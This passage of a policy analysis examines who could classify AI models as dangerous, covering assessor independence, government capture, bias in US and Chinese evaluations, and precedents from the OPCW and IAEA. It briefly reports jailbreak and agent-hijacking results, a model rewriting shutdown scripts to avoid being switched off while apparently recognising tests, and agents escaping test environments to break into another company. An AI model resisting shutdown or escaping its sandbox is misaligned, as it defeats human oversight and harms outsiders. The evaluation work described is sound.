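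A shortage of assessors also limits what a clearinghouse can do. If ten firms hold licences, but only four can test for biological weapons and two of those have recent ties to the developer, the clearinghouse has two firms to choose from, and the developer can easily guess which it will get. Grants for new firms, and paperwork requirements that a small firm can meet, would do as much for independence as a stricter conflict rule. Until there are more assessors, a workable rule would exclude anyone with a current financial interest in the developer, require disclosure of past employment, and have a second team without those ties repeat part of the work.

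## Capture by governments, and bias against foreign models

A publicly funded assessor doesn't depend on the companies it judges, but it does depend on a government. That government may have its own stake in the result, as the Department of War did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It can influence findings by choosing who runs the assessor, how much money the assessor gets, what it may publish, which models it examines and whether it has access to them. A government therefore seldom needs to risk a scandal by rewriting a finding.

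### Appointment and dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For ninety years, Congress could protect the heads of some federal agencies by letting the president dismiss them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so everyone who uses it must answer to the president. In the majority's view, that power includes writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

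On 14 September President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) treats the post as a warning. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that since *Slaughter* every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A new cabinet department, an office that can block releases and a FINRA-style body for AI under the Treasury would therefore all report to an official the president can fire.

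This goes a little further than the ruling, which covers only one commission, but the Congressional Research Service also thinks that similar protections at dozens of agencies are now legally vulnerable. An agency that could block a model would almost certainly be using executive power. A body that only tests models and publishes the results might not be, but the Court declined to say where executive power ends. The more power Congress gives a federal classifier over developers, therefore, the harder it is to protect the classifier's members from dismissal by the president. The FRONTIER Act's private assessors are not fully insulated from the president either, because the president could dismiss the official who licenses them at will.

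Congress could still slow a president down by requiring Senate confirmation, a quorum or a supermajority vote. If three members of a five-member board came from the president's party, a rule requiring four votes would mean that at least one member from outside the party had to agree. But the president could dismiss the other two members and leave their seats empty, so that the board could not decide anything. Developers could then release any model if the law allowed release unless the board objected, but none if it required the board's clearance first.

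Gadinis proposes that auditors check the laboratories against a written standard from an independent board, modelled on international accounting. The accounting profession set up its own standards committee in 1973. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise its rules unless the committee changed, and in 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's full-time members left their firms and were paid by a separate foundation. Since 2009, a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power.

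Under this design, no president could fill the board alone. But the design suits writing criteria better than labelling particular models, where a government has more reason to interfere. The board also owed its independence partly to pressure from a government agency, which an AI board might not get.

### Budgets, secrecy and the choice of targets

The British government gave UK AISI £240 million in 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, and the institute's budget is about £66 million a year. At that rate the money would last more than three and a half years, which makes it harder for a minister to punish the institute for an unwelcome finding by cutting its next budget. A government can also ignore the institute's findings without cutting its budget. The Trump administration reorganised CAISI, and industry sources told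 the New York Times that the office had been "sidelined", as Hatheway recounts.

In May 2026 the administration was considering whether intelligence officials, including the National Security Agency, should oversee reviews of new models. These agencies have the skills to judge hacking ability, but they can keep their reports secret. Suppose reviewers honestly find 6 of 10 foreign models and 6 of 10 domestic models harmful. If the government publishes every foreign report but only the favourable domestic ones, the public sees a failure rate of 60% for foreign models and zero for domestic ones, even though every published report is accurate. A classifier should therefore be free to announce each review and the resulting label, even when the evidence must stay secret.

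The choice of targets can have the same effect. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's NIST, to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. CAISI must also assess the abilities of American systems, but according to the summary in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the instruction to publish applies only to the Chinese ones. CAISI is also the American industry's main point of contact in the government, so the same office helps American developers and judges their foreign competitors.

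### The block on British access

Britain has no major AI developer, so UK AISI looks more neutral than CAISI but depends on foreign companies for models to test. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without giving it to UK AISI. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

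Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (republished in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). A senior US official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared models with partners. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). UK AISI had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the policy either had exceptions or only required that US authorities test models first.

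There is a reasonable case for going first, because a model that is good at finding software flaws might find them in American government systems, and each extra organisation that holds it adds a chance of a leak. UK AISI had also let models act against real outsiders during its July tests, although the official did not give that as a reason. The drawback is that an outside institute may see a model only after the launch, too late for its findings to affect the decision to release it.

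The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He cautioned that countries that rely on other people's technology have to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

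While the block was in place, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations offering Britain as an "honest broker" on AI. Nothing suggests that UK AISI has softened a finding to please Washington. But it knows it could lose access again, and a Chinese official would have reason to wonder whether it would publish something that embarrassed the White House. UK AISI could reduce this doubt by publishing a list of every model it requested, with the dates of the request and of any access. Access agreements could also require developers to give all approved evaluators access on the same day, although a government order would override such a clause.

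### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hidden instructions that diverted them from the user's task (agent hijacking). DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

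Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests do not support the word "adversary". A model that is easy to hijack is harmful to its users, but poor security is no evidence that its maker wants to hurt them. The narrative test is also one-sided, because it checks for only one government's false claims. An even-handed version would test every model in several languages on misleading claims from both governments. The choice of language can affect the results. CAISI later found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

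CAISI's methods were clearer in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The table gives the share of tasks solved on six of the nine.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
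| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θ_i and each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the chance that the model solves the task is

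p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

The result depends on the mix of tests. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, and DeepSeek's model was close to the leaders in science and mathematics but far behind in hacking and abstract puzzles. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about as good as American models only two months old. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant gap while CAISI's showed a widening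 one.

CAISI has a good defence against the charge of bias. It chose its benchmarks in advance, gave the models equal computing budgets, used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. It also used private tests, which are harder to train for. It reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, although in 2025 it had found that DeepSeek's models cost more. One weakness is that CAISI estimated the hacking score of 32% from a subset of the tasks.

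Other estimates of the lag are shorter. DeepSeek concedes a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. UK AISI put the leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. UK AISI also found that the gap had narrowed since 2025, so the evaluators disagree more about the trend than about who leads.

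Later findings were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) judged that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with abilities similar to those of an American model from December 2025. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, and it never refused in ten tests of building working attacks on software.

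On 23 July UK AISI joined CAISI to test Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. On a benchmark of 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the American models averaged 76.2%. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, points out that the institutes did not name the American models. The best American model in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report two weeks earlier had scored only 57.2% on the same benchmark, so readers cannot tell which models Kimi K3 was compared with, and nobody outside the institutes can repeat the comparison.

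### Chinese evaluations of American models

Chinese researchers have also tested American models, and their results don't simply favor Chinese ones. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026), written mostly by researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tested 22 models from both countries on 94 kinds of risk, with and without five jailbreak methods. Anthropic's Claude models were the safest in these tests. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models were level with them or close behind, while Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama held up less well under attack. One DeepSeek version tuned for long reasoning was less safe than the ordinary version. The benchmark is public, so an American laboratory can rerun it.

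In November, Concordia AI, which evaluates models for Chinese developers and others, compared a newer version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two Chinese rivals. DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fee agreed in advance and had no right to change the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) placed the model's dangerous abilities below those of the best American and Chinese models in all five areas it tested. It also found that jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Without added guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off, though Concordia AI cautions that the model often seemed to recognise tests of this kind.

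Chinese officials have been harsher. On 8 July a vulnerability database affiliated with the industry ministry warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It alleged that some versions could send users' locations and identifiers to Anthropic without consent, and advised users to uninstall them or upgrade, according to *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). "Backdoor" suggests a hostile purpose, but an outsider could check the claim about what the software transmits by running the affected versions and recording their traffic.

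In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. His first concern was threats to China's "political security", including rumours and harmful information that hostile forces produce with AI. The American test for Communist Party narratives reflects a similar worry. A shared classifier would have trouble with either concern, because each government would want it to treat the other's political speech as a security risk.

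### Why unequal results do not prove bias

A neutral classifier will find more fault with one side's models if those models are worse. Evaluators with no American loyalties have also found DeepSeek's models weak against jailbreaks or Claude unusually strong, which makes the gap between 94% and 8% in CAISI's jailbreak test look less suspicious. Equal results would not prove fairness, since a classifier trying to look balanced could overlook faults in the weaker side's models.

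The test setup can still account for much of a gap between American and Chinese models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the safeguards of American models as the public gets them, with the separate filters that developers add. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without such filters. Suppose an American model complies with 10% of harmful requests with filters and 40% without, while a Chinese model complies with 20% and 50%. The two differ by 10 points if both have filters or neither does. They differ by 40 points if only the American model has filters, and 30 of those points come from the setup.

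CAISI disclosed this choice, which it made because anyone can download the Chinese models and run them without filters, which is impossible with a closed American model. But many people use DeepSeek through the company's own service, where the filters may matter a good deal. Concordia AI found that guardrails raised DeepSeek's resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points and cut the rate at which the model rewrote shutdown scripts from 40% to 12%. A fair report would give separate results for the filtered service and the downloaded model.

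### How to detect bias

To avoid bias, a classifier should first give every model the same tests, with the same prompts, computing budget, tools and number of attempts. Identical settings can still be unfair if they suit one side's models better. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests after finding that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. Each developer could submit its preferred settings in advance, and the classifier could run every model under both the common settings and the developer's own.

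Hiding the models' identities helps protect the parts of a test that need judgment from bias. The staff who run a model will usually know which one it is, but the graders who decide whether its answers are harmful don't need to. Style, language and refusals may still reveal the model, so the classifier could also measure the graders' bias directly. It could take 2,000 answers from American and Chinese models and label a random half "American" and the rest "Chinese". If graders marked 30% of the first group harmful and 36% of the second, the difference would be almost three times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance. With only 200 answers, the same difference could easily be due to chance. The same test works for AI graders, which may have learned national biases from their training data.

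Publishing the test questions lets the other side check them for slant, but it also lets developers train their models on them. DeepSeek's model did worst, relative to its rivals, on tests that included CAISI's private ones. This could be because developers had tuned their models to public benchmarks, or because CAISI had picked private tests that suited American models. A classifier could settle the matter by publishing half of its questions and giving the private half to an institute in a third country, which would check them for slant and release them once they were out of date.

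That institute could also repeat the tests. A joint assessment such as the one of Kimi K3 is less convincing than two separate ones, because partners share methods and mistakes. It would be better for each institute to run the tests alone and then exchange sealed results. Small differences between their results would mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the browser-flaw benchmark in CAISI's report and about 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. China might prefer that Singapore or Brazil repeat the tests, if either had the equipment and staff, because Britain is an American ally and the White House has already interrupted British access to American models once.

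All these checks apply only to models that the classifier chooses to examine. Suppose two countries each have 20 frontier models, five of them harmful, and a classifier in one country examines all 20 foreign models but only four domestic ones, picked at random. Even if it never makes a mistake, it will label five foreign models harmful and, on average, one domestic model. On average, it labels a quarter of the models it examines in each group harmful, so comparing those rates doesn't reveal the bias. The bias appears only in the share of models examined, which is 100% for foreign models and 20% for domestic ones.

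A classifier may examine more models from one country than another without being biased. For example, testers can download an open-weight Chinese model but need the developer's help to test a closed American one properly. The classifier should therefore publish a log of every case it considered, including those it dropped and those where it could not get access. It could also stop choosing cases itself and examine every model that exceeds a fixed level of ability or number of users, whoever made it.

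## Classifiers between rival states

A classifier can lose its mandate when one side dislikes a finding, even if it examines both sides' models in the same way. The international team that investigated chemical attacks in Syria lost its mandate this way. That team and the one that replaced it are the fullest precedent for an outside body blaming a state over a great power's objections.

### The joint investigation in Syria

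Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. New reports of attacks soon reached the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, and in 2014 it set up a fact-finding mission. The mission could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but it had no mandate to attribute an attack to anyone.

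On 7 August 2015 the UN Security Council filled this gap by unanimously creating the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism. The Council asked it to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", the people, groups or governments responsible for each attack. Russia, Syria's main ally, voted in favour. But the mandate lasted only a year. The Council renewed it in November 2016, and each further renewal needed a new resolution, which Russia could veto.

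A panel of three led the work. It graded the evidence in each case as overwhelming, substantial, sufficient or insufficient, and named a perpetrator only if the evidence was at least sufficient. By October 2017 it had blamed the Syrian armed forces for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two.

The most disputed finding concerned Khan Shaykhun, a town where sarin killed more than 80 people in April 2017. The investigators considered the town too dangerous to visit, so they relied on witnesses, images, samples collected by others and laboratory work. Their strongest evidence was that the sarin contained impurities that matched the ingredients in Syria's former stockpile.

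Russia objected that nobody had inspected the site and that Syria's opponents had handled the samples. It also pointed out that, according to the panel's own report, hospital records showed 57 patients arriving before the attack, and the panel had not established whether this was bad record-keeping or a sign of staging. These were real weaknesses, but they do not easily explain the match with Syria's stockpile.

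Russia vetoed the renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out, arguing that the Council should read the report first. It vetoed a second draft on 16 November. The next day it vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the mechanism for 30 days, which 12 of the 15 members supported, and the mandate expired. Russia, which had accepted the investigators before their findings were known, ended their work after the findings went against its ally.

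### The team created by majority vote

The OPCW's members have no vetoes. On 27 June 2018 a special session voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation identify the perpetrators of chemical weapons attacks in Syria. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71. The new Investigation and Identification Team took only cases where the fact-finding mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and on which the joint mechanism had not reported.

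The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which UN human rights inquiries also use. This is lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The team is not a court, but states have used its findings to justify penalties.

The table lists the findings of the joint mechanism and of the team's first four reports, which came out between 2020 and 2024.

| Investigators | Place and date of attack | Weapon | Perpetrator named |
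|---|---|---|---|
| Joint mechanism | Talmenes, April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian armed forces |
| Joint mechanism | Sarmin and Qmenas, March 2015 (two attacks) | Chlorine | Syrian armed forces |
| Joint mechanism | Marea, August 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State |
| Joint mechanism | Umm Hawsh, September 2016 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State |
| Joint mechanism | Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government |
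| OPCW team | Ltamenah, March 2017 (three attacks) | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
| OPCW team | Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| OPCW team | Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| OPCW team | Marea, September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State |

Nine of the 12 findings are against the government and three are against Islamic State. Those three are only weak evidence of impartiality, because no member state was defending Islamic State and the investigators risked nothing by blaming it.

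Russia objected mainly on legal grounds, arguing that only the Security Council may assign blame and that the members should have amended the convention if they wanted the OPCW to do it. Supporters answered that the convention already lets members take the measures needed to ensure compliance. An amendment fails if a single member votes against it, so Russia's preferred route would have given it back the veto it had just lost.

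Russia also attacked the evidence, especially on Douma, where 43 people died. In a dissenting assessment that was later leaked, a former OPCW inspector concluded that someone had probably placed the two gas cylinders by hand. The team considered and rejected this possibility in 2023, after studying 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples. Syria had refused to deal with the team, so it worked without access to the site. Since the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the new authorities have let OPCW staff visit suspected sites, and investigators can now check some of the old findings against local records.

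### Unanimity or majority rule

An accused power can end an investigation if decisions must be unanimous. If a majority is enough, it can still say that it never agreed to the investigation and reject the findings. Russia ended an investigation in 2017 and has rejected the work of the new team on these grounds since 2018. It also tried to block the team's funding, but members approved the money in November 2018 by 99 votes to 27.

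Majority rule kept the investigators at work for years longer, and their findings led the OPCW's members to suspend Syria's voting rights in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. But only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every state, and Russia still had its veto there. A majority can therefore keep a classifier running but have little power to act on its findings.

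The choice is harder for the United States and China, because a body with two members has no majority when they disagree. Adding a third voting member would only make them fight over that appointment, as they would over the chair of a party-appointed panel. A large organisation could outvote either country, but neither would be likely to hand over its secrets after losing the vote.

Changing what happens by default when states can't agree would help more. The joint mechanism closed unless the Security Council voted to keep it open. If it had stayed open until the Council voted to close it, Russia could not have ended it with a veto, and Russia's opponents could have vetoed any resolution to close it. The accused power could still have withheld access and money, so this rule would keep a classifier in existence without securing the evidence it needs.

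### Inspectors and governors in the nuclear case

The International Atomic Energy Agency separates fact-finding from judgment. Its inspectors visit sites, measure nuclear material and report to the director general, who passes their findings to a board of 35 member states. The board decides whether a state has broken its obligations and can refer the case to the Security Council. The inspectors can therefore describe unexplained uranium without accusing a state of a violation.

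On 12 June 2025 the board declared Iran in non-compliance, its first such finding against the country in almost 20 years. Nineteen members voted in favour, three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) voted against, and 11 abstained. The resolution followed a report that Iran had failed to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day.

Iran accused the agency and its director general, Rafael Grossi, of bias. It said that the report was political, that some of the evidence came from Israel and that the vote had given Israel a pretext for its attack. In July it suspended cooperation with the agency. There is no evidence that the vote caused the attack. The board had judged whether Iran had met its duties to inspectors, not whether it was building a bomb. Grossi said a few days later, after the war had begun, that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic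 effort to build one.

Separating the inspectors' report from the states' vote gave the inspectors little protection, since Iran blamed them for the states' decision. But people could still read the factual report apart from the vote. An AI classifier could improve on this by publishing, before any vote, a plain statement of what it had not found. For example, inspectors who reported that a laboratory had exceeded a limit on computing power could add that they had seen no sign of a planned attack.

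### Attributing cyberattacks without governments

Cyberattacks are often harder to attribute than air strikes, because attackers work through other people's computers and can copy another group's methods. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code meant to look North Korean, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Governments often base their attributions on secret intelligence, so outsiders can't check them.

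In *Stateless Attribution* (2017), John Davis and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium with no government members and no power to punish anyone. Experts from technology companies, universities and similar bodies would investigate major cyberattacks when the victim asked for help and cooperated. They would then publish their evidence and methods so that other experts could challenge them.

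No government has given such a body this role, plausibly for several reasons. Some of the best evidence comes from spying on the attackers, and a government that shares it may lose the source. Governments also like to choose when to accuse someone. One that is negotiating with a rival may prefer to keep quiet about an attack, but an independent consortium would publish its findings anyway. Membership is another difficulty. Many of the companies with the most useful data are American, and Microsoft commissioned the RAND study, so Russia or China could easily call the consortium a Western project. Security companies and groups of allied governments also already publish attributions, which are less neutral but quicker to arrange.

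When attackers use an AI model, the company that runs it may have a record of every request, which would give investigators extra evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had released too little technical detail for them to check its account. A consortium could have examined the records in confidence and published its own view. But it would have had no company records to examine if the attackers had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

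### Who would judge a violation of an AI agreement

Most proposals for international AI agreements are more precise about the rules than about who decides whether someone has broken them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22.

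The treaty would have a technical body to run the monitoring and an Executive Council above it, which would at first include only the two countries. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a state would have five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation, and the council could then act as "a neutral arbitrator". If the council confirmed the violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "protective actions", which in extreme cases include cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence.

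But the council decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions, so a finding against China or the United States would need the accused country's own vote. The council is therefore neutral only when the accused is a third country. In a dispute between its two founders, it would have the same weakness the Security Council had over Syria.

For those disputes, Scher and colleagues rely instead on each power watching the other with its own satellites, spies and inspectors. Either power could take protective action if it had credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. The researchers argue that this gives each side the assurance it needs with the least loss of independence. Each side would therefore classify the other's conduct for itself. The council would review whether any use of force had been necessary and proportionate, but if the usual consensus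 rule applied, a member that had used force could block an unfavourable review.

The veto works better before training than after a violation. Any training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so either could block it. Blocking a run prevents the possible danger, whereas vetoing a finding of violation protects the violator. Either side could abuse its veto by blocking harmless runs, but the other could retaliate in the same way.

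The same idea could improve the treaty's short-notice inspections, which the council has to approve. If the AI council's consensus rule covers inspections, the suspect could block one by itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council votes against it within 12 hours. With that rule, a two-member council could stop an inspection only if both members voted against it. No state has ever requested such an inspection under the convention, so nobody knows how well the rule would work under pressure.

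The treaty's numerical limits would at least leave less to argue about, which is partly why Scher and colleagues chose them. They cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Their ban on research is much less exact. It covers training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and a division with a representative from every member state would decide what that means. Two laboratories could publish similar papers and receive different labels, depending on which countries' representatives were more persuasive.

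### National institutes and a possible global body

A different plan would have government scientists make the judgments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposed a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would examine every model above a compute threshold. If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that its development paused. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models.

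The institutes would have to be convinced that a model does not pose such a risk, so any doubt would count against the developer. This test is demanding because, in UK AISI's view (also quoted by Scholefield and colleagues), evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A developer would probably also need other evidence, such as proof that its safeguards would hold even if the model were more capable than the tests had shown.

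The plan's main difficulty is access. An institute may be able to examine secret details only of models developed in its own country, so the others would have to recognise its results. In practice, an American institute would clear American models and a Chinese institute would clear Chinese ones. Each would answer to a government with a stake in the outcome, and the proposed treaty names nobody to settle disagreements between institutes. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion. It could also recheck a sample of each institute's tests.

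Robert Trager and others have proposed certifying countries instead of models. An International Artificial Intelligence Organization would check whether each country enforced common standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Uncertified countries would therefore face trade restrictions automatically, without a vote on punishment. But refusing to certify the United States or China would cut other members off from a leading supplier, and they might press the organisation to find a reason to certify that country.

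Governments have been vaguer. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests before release and assessment by qualified outsiders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. This resembles the IAEA's division of work, in which experts check compliance and states respond, but the statement leaves open who would declare a violation. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

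Three weeks later, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio proposed a narrower body in an open letter. They were concerned about AI models that escape their test environments and break into other organisations' computers. In July more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had done this to the company Hugging Face, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The 463 signatories wanted developers to keep models with hacking skills off outside networks by default. The international body would set standards for safer connections, keep a register of failures and eventually publish them. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the signatories considered voluntary commitments insufficient. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents were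 mostly engineering failures.

The letter's main recommendations assign this body to record failures and do not mention judging states. That limited role makes it easier to accept. The OPCW's first mission in Syria had a similar role, in that it could report an attack without naming the attacker. People who accept LeCun's explanation can also support the body, since engineers learn from a register of failures. But its staff would still have to classify cases. If a model breaks into a foreign company during a test, the model's owner will want to report an accident, and the victim's government may suspect that someone ordered the break-in.

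### The case against treating the talks as arms control

The American and Chinese governments are discussing AI directly, without an outside body. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a July commentary for the Brookings Institution, argues that each side should use these talks to explain how it tests for and reduces a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. The talks would not be a negotiation, so neither side would limit its own AI in return for a concession. Export controls on chips, China's support for open models and Chinese access to the best American models would stay off the agenda.

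MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the United States and China trust each other too little for anything more ambitious. At a meeting in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards trade and politics. They prefer the example of a statement from later that year, in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each country wanted that policy anyway, so neither depended on the other's promise.

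Others want the talks to achieve more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has called for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The analyst Paul Triolo has suggested a mechanism for managing crises, with agreed red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone setting red lines until the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

Their approach avoids the need for a classifier, because nobody can violate an exchange of information. It would also make it easier for two governments to agree on a common test, which a classifier needs, because they would have spent years comparing their own. The drawback is that an accident may happen before trust develops. If an AI system from one country damaged a hospital network in the other, the two governments would have to decide quickly whether it was an attack, with no agreed way of finding out.

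### The talks in December 2026

So far the talks have mostly followed the modest course. The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that when Xi visited the White House later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to meet again by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that the governments also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

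The channel is the part closest to classification. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. A government whose model had caused damage would have reason to call the damage an accident whether or not it was one, so, like Kydd's peace-seeking mediator, it might need proof to be believed. The two governments could agree in advance to attach the model's activity records to an alert, or to let engineers from a third country read them.

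They would also need to agree on what counts as an incident. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece first published in Forbes, suggests a list that includes stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and serious loss of control, all to be reported within about 72 hours. That deadline may suit an investigation of a theft, but it would be far too slow for an attack still in progress.

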